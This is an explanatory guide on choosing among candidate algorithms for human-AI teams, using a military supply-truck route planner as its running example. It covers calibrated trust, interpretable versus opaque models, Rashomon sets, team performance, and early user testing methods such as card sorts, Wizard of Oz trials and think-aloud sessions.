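Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

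| | "Extensively tested" | "Still undergoing testing" |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets who changed their answer | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Public who changed their answer | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Cadets thus paid attention to the description, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They suggest military education may be the reason but say they can't prove it.

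Skill or effort at the task could account for much of the cadets' lower switching rate, because people who know the answer have less reason to change it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which is another reason for caution in comparing them.

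The experiment also assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets still adjusted their reliance to the claim about testing. In real service such claims ought to be evidence of good advice, so it is reasonable for operators to consider them, but doing so makes operators dependent on whoever makes the claim.

### Two military failures in opposite directions

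The history of the Patriot air and missile defence system, as Razin and Alexander describe it, shows how badly trust can be misplaced. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army reported success against most of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, but 28 American soldiers died in a barracks when it failed to engage one. There were also reports of repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army and its main contractor nevertheless praised and trusted the system.

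During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and the means to see that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements. They did not, because their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it when it displayed something unusual.

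Prewar testing had given little warning. The Army had run a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft, and hundreds of simulated flights. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features absent from the tests. Neither the crews nor the testers had good boundary awareness.

The case is strong evidence that misplaced trust can kill people, but it is of little help in choosing an algorithm. Patriot dates from the Cold War, so its failures can't be blamed on the opacity of modern deep networks, and Razin and Alexander stress that many other factors contributed. A more readable algorithm might have helped the crews question a strange track, but crews ordered to trust the system may not have checked it.

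An earlier disaster involved too little reliance on a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. General training to be more sceptical of machines would have been wrong for that crew.

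### Opaque tools in hospitals

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department looked for breast cancer, one looked for lung cancer, and one estimated the age of children's bones. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first opinions and came with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

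In two of the three departments, radiologists did not incorporate the AI's results into their final judgements. In the third, they did so consistently, after working to reconcile the AI's findings with their own. This is good evidence that an opaque tool can go unused even when it is available. It can't show that opacity alone was the cause, because the tool that radiologists did use was opaque too. The departments also had different tasks, and the study included no readable tool for comparison.

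Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital, is the best-known case of clinicians adopting an opaque model. It uses deep learning to estimate which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes how the hospital introduced it. The developers defined the problem with clinicians, built relationships with the staff who would be affected, left medical decisions to doctors and kept collecting feedback. Nurses monitored the model's output and telephoned the doctors treating patients at risk, who could then examine those patients before deciding what to do.

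So an organization can get people to use a system whose workings they can't read, which counts against any claim that operators will only ever accept interpretable models. However, several of the people who wrote the account had also built the system, and it concerns one hospital that put in a great deal of work. Adoption is also not the same as calibrated trust, since people can adopt a tool and follow its errors. We can't tell from this case whether an equally accurate interpretable model would have needed less effort. The approach also transfers poorly to the truck, where the soldier has ten seconds and no nurse to call her.

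### Why calibration is the aim

Razin and Alexander point out that suppliers have an interest in maximizing trust, while testers should want users to trust the system as much as it deserves. For example, the convoy might have to choose a road 100 times, 80 in dry weather and 20 after heavy rain. In this example, the planner is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 50% after rain, while the soldier choosing by herself is right 70% of the time in both conditions.

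- If she never relies on the planner, she gets 70 choices right.
- If she always relies on it, she gets 76 + 10 = 86 right.
- If she relies on it in the dry and on herself after rain, she gets 76 + 14 = 90 right.

Building an operator's trust helps at first, since 86 is better than 70. But a crew that trusts the planner everywhere performs worse than one that trusts it selectively, even though it would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire. This difference in performance matters more if a wrong turn in wet conditions leaves three trucks stuck in a field.

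Operators find it harder to stay selective about when to trust an algorithm after it has succeeded for a long time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more overreliance errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This doesn't justify choosing a less accurate algorithm, but a crew whose planner rarely fails needs some other reminder of when it might.

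The algorithm affects whether selective trust is possible. A second planner might also be right 86% of the time, but make errors at the same rate on wet and dry roads. The soldier would then do best to rely on it always, and she would get 86 choices right. The first planner is no more accurate on its own, but she can get 90 right with it if she knows how rain affects it.

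## Drawing up the list of candidate algorithms

Trials with operators take time, so a tester can usually compare only a few algorithms this way. Whoever draws up the shortlist therefore settles a good deal in advance. If developers simply pick the three most accurate models, the soldiers may never see one whose behaviour they could have learned to predict. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. Write down what the operator must be able to predict, and how quickly.
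2. Set the minimum performance that the job requires.
3. Include at least one interpretable model, if any can reach that minimum.
4. Record why the other algorithms did not make the list.

For the supply trucks, the statement about prediction might read: "Within ten seconds of the lead truck leaving its route, the operator can say whether it will rejoin the road and whether trucks tend to get stuck in these conditions." The tester should write this before anybody proposes an algorithm, because a developer who already has a favourite will tend to list the things that algorithm makes easy to predict.

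Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, advise starting with the performance threshold, then considering costs, time limits, the users' abilities and the law. They put the threshold first because a model that falls short of it has no practical value, however well people understand it. The threshold should come from the job, such as how many stuck trucks the convoy can tolerate. If it comes from the best candidate's score, only that algorithm and closely related ones will pass. If the operator can overrule the system, the threshold should apply to their joint results, because a model that is less accurate by itself can do better with a person.

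A useful record of excluded algorithms includes the figures behind each decision, so that somebody can reopen the question if the figures change. An entry might read "Tree ensemble: right on 86% of test tracks, against 85% for the rule list, with the same failures on wet slopes" rather than just "Not suitable".

### Legal requirements

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to the list, though neither requires an interpretable model. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

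These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The act exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover the army's trucks, but it may well cover a hospital's diagnostic tool.

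The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive doesn't cover an unarmed supply truck, but a tester could reasonably borrow its wording.

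### Whether understandability costs accuracy

Engineers commonly assume that more accurate types of model are harder to understand. Herm and colleagues found much the same ranking across the literature, with deep networks as the most accurate and least explainable, followed by ensembles, support vector machines, decision trees and linear regression. If this ranking always held, an interpretable candidate would always be less accurate than the more complex ones.

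Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. She points out that a chart of this trade-off in a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as rainfall, slope and load. She says simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once it is properly prepared.

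One of her examples is a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's power grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Significant improvements came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. The most accurate models in the end were small ones with meaningful inputs. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure the benefit of interpreting the results, because nobody learns from a model and then improves it.

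Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a deep network, though, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. Her point about data-entry errors also applies to other models. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 27% chance (0.99^130) of containing no mistakes. A model that needs only three inputs can therefore lose less accuracy when it moves from the laboratory to everyday use.

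Rudin explains why simple, accurate models turn up so often with the idea of the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes the set as

R(F, f\*, ε) = { f ∈ F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f\* is the best model and ε is the extra error one will accept. If the best track classifier gets 10% of tracks wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every classifier that gets 11% or fewer wrong.

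Whether a truck gets stuck depends partly on things that nobody measured, so the data cannot separate the best classifier from many others that fit almost equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) treats this noise as the cause of large sets of near-equal models, called Rashomon sets. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a set must contain a simpler model. Roughly, every large enough cluster of similar complex models contains a simple one that approximates them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates this with a set that has room for four separate clusters and therefore contains at least four simple models.

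Computing the whole set of models that perform about equally well is usually impractical, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for judging whether it is large. A tester can run several very different algorithms on the same data, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simpler model may do as well. If one is far ahead, there is less reason to expect a simple model to match it.

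This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, and doesn't guarantee that one exists. "Simple" in the mathematics can mean a polynomial of lower degree, which would be no help to a soldier. Finding the simple model can also be hard work. One method that Rudin describes searches for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the accuracy one would give up to make the model one rule shorter. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Asking the developer for the best model at several values of λ would show what each extra rule buys. Rudin concedes that many organizations have nobody trained to build such models, so an interpretable candidate may lose because nobody worked hard on it. She objects to comparisons between a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 and a deep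 network from 2018 for that reason.

The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in a 2019 essay on black-box decisions in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and this was justified because it did work. In his view, careful testing can justify using an opaque AI tool in the same way, and insisting on a less accurate tool that is easier to understand could harm patients.

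The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since London defends opaque tools when they are more accurate than interpretable ones, and Rudin doubts that they usually are. They do differ on who has to prove what, as London would ask only for proof that the tool works. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

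That proof can mislead if the tool works for the wrong reason. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Such a network could score well in one hospital and fail in the next. The comparison with aspirin also overlooks the operator's need to know when not to use a tool. A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works still knows which patients shouldn't take it, but the soldier may have no such list for her route planner. London's argument is strongest when testers have identified an opaque tool's limits. For a shortlist, Rudin's weaker proposal seems the better rule, because it takes little effort and still allows an opaque model to be chosen if its merits justify it.

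### What users made of the different algorithms

Herm and colleagues asked prospective users how easy different models are to understand, whereas arguments about the trade-off usually rely on the researcher's own idea of this. They trained five kinds of model to detect heart disease from 13 facts about a patient and to detect tumours in brain scans. They then had 201 medical students rate how self-explanatory they found each model's output, from 1 to 7. The students saw each model's natural form of explanation, such as a drawing of the decision tree, but no explanation for the deep network.

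| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

Students rated both kinds of tree above linear regression, which was supposed to be the easiest to understand. Herm and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is much less gradual than people assume and depends on the task. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar conclusion with four other datasets.

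Herm and colleagues also call the deep network's advantage on simple data almost negligible. That is fair in comparison with the support vector machine, which was two points behind, but the decision tree, the students' favourite, was ten points behind. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 303 patients, that is little evidence that the algorithms perform equally well. The linear model's 44% accuracy on brain scans is stranger, because answering "no tumour" every time would have been right in 55% of cases. Rudin's complaint about weak competitors seems to apply here.

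The ratings have problems of their own. Students never saw all 100 trees of the random forest, so its rating is probably too high. They also had no time limit, and nobody asked them to predict what a model would do. In another experiment, 98 students rated explanations added to the deep network's outputs on brain scans. Highlighting the relevant area raised the median rating from 2 to 6, higher than any interpretable model's rating on that task. But the earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal showed that people can rate an explanation highly without predicting the model any better.

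In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied the same question for models used in public policy. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. But they did not find that interpretable models were easier to explain, which counts against the assumption behind her advice. So an interpretable model on the shortlist still has to be tested with operators.

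### Tasks without an interpretable rival

On the brain scans, the deep network scored 23 points higher than the next best model. Interpretable methods that work on a table of measurements are hard to apply to images, where the inputs are thousands of pixels and no single pixel means anything on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that "interpretable" is much harder to define there.

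Rudin's partial solution resembles the Prototype method that Hase and Bansal tested, except that her network compares parts of pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head to one stored example of a clay-colored sparrow and the throat to another, then add up the weighted similarities. The comparisons it displays are the ones it used to reach the answer. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. For the truck, the screen could show the patch of track next to the stored patch of mud that it most resembled. The soldier could check that match at a glance but could not see why the two patches were scored as similar, because a deep network computes the scores.

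No interpretable model can hold a conversation or draft a plan from a loose request. For jobs that seem to require this, the tester should record that no interpretable candidate reached the minimum, and ask whether the job really needs open-ended language. Perhaps a language model could turn the soldier's spoken request into a short form with a destination, a deadline and roads to avoid. The soldier could check the form, and a planner with stated goals could choose the route. This would confine the opaque model to a step whose result she can read.

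### Why the most accurate model may not give the best team

In the earlier convoy example, the soldier did better with a planner whose errors she could foresee than with an equally accurate one whose errors she could not. The same advantage can outweigh a difference in accuracy. Suppose model A is right in 90% of all cases and nobody can foresee its errors. Model B is right in only 85%. It gets 96.25% right in four fifths of cases and 40% right in the remaining fifth, which the operator can recognize, such as steep tracks after rain:

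0.8 × 96.25% + 0.2 × 40% = 77% + 8% = 85%

The operator is right 80% of the time on her own. With model A, she does best to accept every answer, which gives 90%. If she took over a fifth of the cases at random, the result would drop to 88%. With model B, she can take over exactly the fifth in which it does badly:

77% + 0.2 × 80% = 77% + 16% = 93%

The team with the less accurate model thus does better by three points, but this depends on the operator. She has to be right in more than 65% of the hard cases for the team to beat model A. If she is right in 80% of the hard cases she recognizes, she has to recognize at least five in eight for the team to match model A. The advantage also disappears if she takes over about a quarter of the easy cases by mistake. A tester can measure these rates only with operators.

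Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out when a person should accept a model's advice. In their setting, a right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer oneself costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a, she should accept the advice when the model's chance of being right is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

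For an operator who is right 80% of the time, with β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 − 0.05 = 75%. Below it she ignores the advice, so the model's accuracy in those cases doesn't matter to the team. Developers could therefore trade accuracy in those cases for accuracy where she will rely on the advice.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to do this on four real datasets and two artificial ones, with simulated users who followed the formula exactly. They measured *expected utility*, which rises with the model's confidence in the right answer, and *empirical utility*, which counts only how the decisions turned out. Expected utility rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but empirical utility rose in only three, all on artificial data, and fell on every real dataset. Part of the apparent gain in expected utility may have come from models becoming more confident in answers they already had right.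 On one credit dataset, the new model had low confidence in every case, so the simulated user did all the work.

The reasoning is sound, but these experiments don't show that developers can reliably train a better teammate this way. A tester can still look for a model like B among the existing candidates, which takes no special training method.

Real people complicate matters further because they don't follow a formula. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each 30-turn game, players had to balance trying new machines against returning to the best one so far. They picked a machine, saw an agent's suggestion and could then change their pick. The researchers counted the points lost compared with always playing the best machine.

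Playing alone, the two best agents lost 22 and 23 points. They used nearly the same method, but the better one explored less near the end of the game. People teamed with it lost six fewer points than people teamed with the other, although the agents' solo scores differed by only one point. A third agent, which nearly always repeated the best choice so far, lost 36 points alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the agent that lost 23.

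People switched to an agent's suggestion only about once per game, so the agents mostly affected their later choices. Many people did best with an agent that explored the way they did. Among the 31 people who kept exploring at a steady rate, 39% got their best score with the repetitive agent and 16% with the strongest one, though their average losses with the two agents were about the same.

The six-point gap may be partly due to chance. Pandya and colleagues call it significant, but in their follow-up test, only the difference between the best agent and a mostly random one was significant. They also sorted people into groups by hand. The study is stronger evidence that solo scores can mislead than that matching an agent to its user's habits will help.

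### What a tester can screen without people

Before recruiting participants, a tester can check many properties of an algorithm by computer, including its accuracy, its speed, the fidelity of its explanations and whether a short description covers most of its errors. Testers would save a lot of effort if computer tests could also predict which algorithm people will want to work with.

Siu and colleagues looked for such tests in their 2025 Hanabi experiment. They had AI agents play the card game with one another, 125 games per pairing, and calculated ten measures of each agent's behaviour. Eight of the agents, including one that chose its moves at random, then played with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated both on teamwork, including whether they trusted the agent and found it predictable. The table shows how strongly some of the measures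 correlated with the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| How closely a player's move is tied to the partner's next one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unfamiliar AI partners | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
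| For comparison: score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Most of the correlations shrink when the random agent is excluded. The measures separate a very poor agent from a decent one but are poor at ranking the decent ones. Even the best measure, with a correlation of 0.33, accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings. These results come from eight agents in one card game, so another set of agents could easily produce a different order. Siu and colleagues note that variety might be a fault in other work, such as manufacturing, where people may want a machine to do the same thing each time.

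Counting obviously bad moves looks more useful. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had information showing that the card was unplayable. Such moves made up only about 1% of the agents' actions in the AI-only games, so people notice them disproportionately often. For the truck, a tester could run a thousand simulated trips and count how often the planner chooses a road that its map marks as blocked.

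The experiment is also a reason not to drop every learned policy at this stage. In the 2021 Hanabi study, people clearly preferred the rule-based SmartBot to the learned agent Other-Play, but in this larger experiment the two got similar ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to other learned agents, which were trained to base their play on what the game itself reveals, an approach that discourages private conventions. A tester who had read only the 2021 study might have left these agents off the list.

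## Showing candidates to users early

Operators can start judging the shortlisted candidates long before any of them is finished. Even without a truck, the soldier can find out whether she can predict its planner. Someone shows her some situations, writes down her guesses about what the planner will do, and then shows her its decisions.

Official advice favours early user events but gives little detail on how to run them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends sharing test results with the people who plan how a unit will use the system, as well as with its developers. If soldiers can't predict how the truck will behave on farm tracks, for instance, planners could keep the convoy on roads. CDAO's testing page includes a question on whether programmes have feedback loops for refining models based on results. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a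 professional body, may eventually provide more detail, but its *Proposed Standard* for testing human-AI systems describes a working group still developing an outline.

### From printed cards to silent running

The easiest method is to show operators a stack of cards. The front of each card lists the planner's inputs, such as the map, slope, rain and load, and the back gives its decision. The tester needs only a candidate that runs on a laptop. Cards can show whether operators predict individual decisions correctly and what information they miss. But they leave out time pressure and the surroundings that experienced people use. In *Two Case Studies of Experience Prototyping Machine Learning Systems in the Wild*, Yang (2019) found that physicians could not draw on their experience of making decisions when they had only patient data on paper.

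A recorded run tests the user on a sequence of decisions. The tester plays back a journey, pauses before a decision and asks what comes next, much as Anderson and colleagues did with their strategy game. This shows whether the soldier can follow a route over many junctions and whether she recovers after a wrong guess. It requires logs of the real algorithm running in a simulator or a test vehicle. The soldier can't affect the journey by pressing the stop button, because it has already happened. Pausing only before interesting decisions would give her a hint, so the tester should pause at dull junctions too.

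A mock interface looks finished but displays decisions that the candidate algorithm computed beforehand. It can show whether the soldier finds what she needs within ten seconds. A designer has to build it, and it stops working when the soldier does something for which the tester has no stored decision. Google Design's *Simulating Intelligence* distinguishes early prototypes, which test whether a concept appeals to users, from later ones, which help a team find out whether it can build an accurate enough model. That order makes sense for deciding whether to make a product, but a team choosing between algorithms has to use their real output from the start, because that is where they differ.

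In a simulator the candidate runs live, and the soldier can stop or redirect the truck and see how it responds. A tester can observe reliance directly, for example whether the soldier stops watching after thirty good turns or while answering the radio. Simulator testing takes a lot of software and several hours of each participant's time. It can't show the effects of anything the simulation leaves out, such as the real behaviour of mud and the fear of losing a truck. A learned policy may also act differently on simulated camera images than on real ones.

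Silent running takes the most resources of these methods. The candidate receives live data from real convoys and records what it would have done, while the drivers carry on as usual. This requires sensors on the vehicles, permission from the unit and enough weeks for unusual conditions to occur. The tester learns how often those conditions come up and where the planner and the drivers disagree, and these disagreements make excellent material for printed cards. The method can't show how operators would react to the output, because they don't see it, or whether the road the planner chose was passable. Once a driver turns left where the planner would have gone right, the rest of the planner's route goes untested, and each later decision starts from a place the driver chose.

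### A person behind the curtain

In *Wizard of Oz* testing, a hidden person plays the part of the machine. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, whose wizard is a man operating a machine behind a curtain. Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, trace the practice to work in the 1970s on machines for selling airline tickets, and the name to 1982. Another early example was a voice-controlled "Listening Typewriter", which researchers could watch people use before anyone knew how to build one.

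In their own study, 21 people gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. One researcher stood with the participant and introduced the tasks from a script. Another appeared to be observing but controlled the robot from a laptop. The aim was to learn how people naturally phrase such orders. The method suits that aim because the phrasing depends much more on the people than on how the robot makes decisions.

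Designers of machine-learning systems like the method because it spares them from collecting data and training a model. Browne (2019), *Wizard of Oz Prototyping for Machine Learning Experiences*, is commonly cited for this use. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) cites Browne for the method's purpose, which is to give users the impression of a working system and test their reactions to it. It also cites Browne among those who found machine learning hard to imitate.

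Jansen and Colombo tested how well people can imitate a machine-learning system. They asked ten design students, who had all used machine learning in a project, to play an image-recognition system in a smart kitchen worktop. The students watched a video of 12 ingredients and, for each one, chose the system's answer, right or wrong, and its stated confidence. They could pick from buttons for four kinds of error, including a *similarity error*, such as taking sugar for salt, and a *wild error*, such as taking sugar for a carrot. The students went through the video twice, aiming first for 50% accuracy and then for 70%, and averaged 59% and 69%.

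The students made the kinds of errors a person would make. Most were similarity errors, and in 240 answers the students chose a wild error only three times. They mislabelled coconut oil 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, and one student explained never having used it. Nobody mislabelled the oats or the eggs. The students also tended to give right answers higher confidence, whereas a real model's confidence can be just as high when it is wrong.

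The study was small, and Jansen and Colombo call the results preliminary. But these students had trained models themselves and had the error buttons, so a stand-in without that experience or those buttons would probably do no better. Jansen and Colombo also cite a 2012 review in which only 3.7% of Wizard of Oz studies with robots included deliberate errors.

Trials with a hidden human driver are unsuitable for choosing an algorithm, because the result would be the same whichever algorithm the tester had in mind. Suppose the driver steers the supply truck by remote control. He slows down for deep water and drives round a fallen tree, as the soldier would, and she predicts 19 of his 20 turns. The tester has learned only that soldiers can predict a human driver. The trial may still reveal problems with the interface, such as a stop button that is too small.

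Several proposals reduce the problem. Jansen and Colombo suggest that the hidden person could supply only the right answer while software inserts a preset number of each kind of error at random. The mistakes would be stranger, but users couldn't learn where the system fails because the errors would have no pattern. *Investigating Machine-Learning Interaction with Wizard-of-Oz Experiments* (Sheline and MacLellan, 2018) proposes "restricted-perception" experiments for systems that learn from their users. Giving the hidden driver only the planner's inputs would remove one unfair advantage, though he would still reason about them like a person.

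It is safer to have the real algorithm make the decisions, even if everything else in the prototype is simulated. *NexOz* (Menten, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken) describes a way for developers to start with people simulating the AI functions and add real AI components step by step. To compare planners, developers should make the planner the first real component. A person can type in the soldier's spoken orders until the speech recognition works. Testers of language-model agents now have little reason to use a human stand-in, because they can connect an existing model to a mock-up.

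### Marines who thought they had trained a robot

*This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, used a hidden driver to study whether troops would trust a ground vehicle more if they had trained it themselves. Forty Marines played a video game in which they steered a small robot along corridors, into rooms and across a courtyard. The researchers told 19 of them that the robot was learning from their play, and showed them an on-screen diagram of a neural network that updated after each exercise. They told the other 21 that the game would teach them what the robot could do, and that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley. Each Marine then did a counting task while the real robot searched a courtyard and a building and sent back video.

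In fact the game recorded nothing, and the robot had no autonomy. For the first group, the hidden driver watched each Marine play and noted four choices, such as whether to drive fast or slowly and whether to inspect a box. He then drove the real robot to match those choices. For the second group, he drove it the same way every time.

Before the live search, 12 of the 19 "trainers" chose autonomous mode over remote control, compared with 9 of the other 21. The difference was not significant (p = 0.167), and neither were the differences in trust. On a seven-point trust questionnaire, the trainers averaged 4.79 and the others 4.96. The trainers spent longer in the game, about 19 minutes compared with 15. Yurkovich reports this difference as significant (p = 0.029) based on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

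Yurkovich suggests that users may prefer a robot they have trained. The results are compatible with that but don't show it, and the boast about Silicon Valley may have raised trust in the group that heard it. The researchers also told everyone who asked for remote control that it was broken, which probably lowered their trust. Most importantly, no algorithm learned anything. A real learning algorithm might have picked up the wrong habit from a Marine's play, and we can't tell from the study whether he would have predicted it.

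The most useful recommendation in Yurkovich's thesis is to show users a playback of the robot's behaviour before they work with it live. Yurkovich recommends this because the Marines were still working out how the robot behaved while they did the counting task.

### Whom to recruit and what to tell them

Participants should be the kind of people who will operate the system. A developer who knows that the planner avoids unfamiliar surfaces will predict its behavior far better than an operator would, and a hand-picked crew may be unusually able and eager to please. The group should include newcomers and experienced operators, since experts in the 2021 Hanabi experiment judged the learned agent more harshly than novices did. It should also include people with no interest in AI.

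Such people are hard to get. Yurkovich's participants were close to ideal, because 37 of the 40 were in the last week of an advanced infantry course. But their training took priority, and because of that and a snowstorm, the researchers lost two days of testing and had 40 participants instead of 50. Yurkovich recommends that the Marine Corps set aside a period each spring and autumn when an infantry unit is available for experiments. Testers without such an arrangement should book operators before the prototype is ready.

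The tester should tell participants what operators will know in service, including what the system is for, what information it uses and how to stop it. She should leave out the type of algorithm and any claims about its quality. Such claims can change how far people rely on a system, as they did with the West Point cadets. She should also tell participants that the test is of the system, not of them, and that it includes more difficult cases than they would normally meet. If any part of the system is fake, she should tell them afterwards. Yurkovich explained the deceptions to each Marine and asked again for consent to use the data.

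### Choosing the cases

A set of 24 cases might contain 12 routine ones picked at random from ordinary journeys, six in rare conditions and six in which a candidate fails. Participants need the routine cases to learn what normal behaviour looks like, and the failures to show whether they would notice one. Every candidate should face the same situations, including some where the candidates disagree, and the supplier shouldn't choose the situations.

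Failure cases can come from computer tests. Before there are any results, a tester can work out what to look for using a method proposed in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025). It starts with a diagram of how the person and the machine each observe, orient, decide and act. The tester marks every point where one passes something to the other, asks what could go wrong there, and traces the causes and effects through the diagram.

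Their example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendation keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, a controller may start to ignore it or may follow it blindly. Larwood and colleagues didn't test this with controllers, so the method gives a tester a list of suspicions to check with operators. Six of their questions about machine behaviour translate easily into cases for the truck:

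| Question about the system | Case to show the soldier |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | An ordinary track that the planner misjudges |
| Bias: do the errors have a pattern? | Several steep tracks after rain |
| Variability: does the same input get the same output? | One fork, run three times |
| Stability: does a small change make a big difference? | Two forks that differ by a minute's travel time |
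| Uncertainty: how does it handle and report doubt? | A rain gauge that contradicts the camera |
| Robustness: what happens at the edge of its range? | The first snow of the winter |

### Running a session

In a *think-aloud* session, participants say what they are thinking as they work. Jansen and Colombo's logs showed that students avoided wild errors, but only their spoken comments showed why. They had looked at the labels on the buttons and picked a mistake that seemed natural. For the truck, a session could go like this:

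1. Show the situation without the decision. Ask the soldier what the truck will do next and how sure she is, and write down the answer.
2. Ask what she is basing her guess on.
3. Reveal the decision and let her react before saying anything.
4. Ask whether she would press the stop button, and what change in the situation would have led to a different decision. The tester can run the candidate on the changed case to see whether she is right.
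5. After the last case, ask her to write a warning about the planner for the next crew.

Comparing that warning with the candidate's known errors quickly checks her boundary awareness. The tester should use neutral prompts such as "What makes you say that?", because a leading question such as "Did you notice the rain?" will affect every answer that follows. Talking also takes time, so she should work through some cases silently within the ten-second limit and discuss them afterwards over a replay. Each revealed answer teaches her something, so the tester should withhold the answers to the last few cases to see what she has learned by then.

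### How many sessions

If a problem shows up in a given session with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a problem has probability p of appearing in any one session, the chance of missing it in all n sessions is (1 − p)^n. Usability testers often assume p = 0.31 for ordinary software, so the chance of seeing the problem at least once in five sessions is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. The common advice that five users are enough is based on this calculation.

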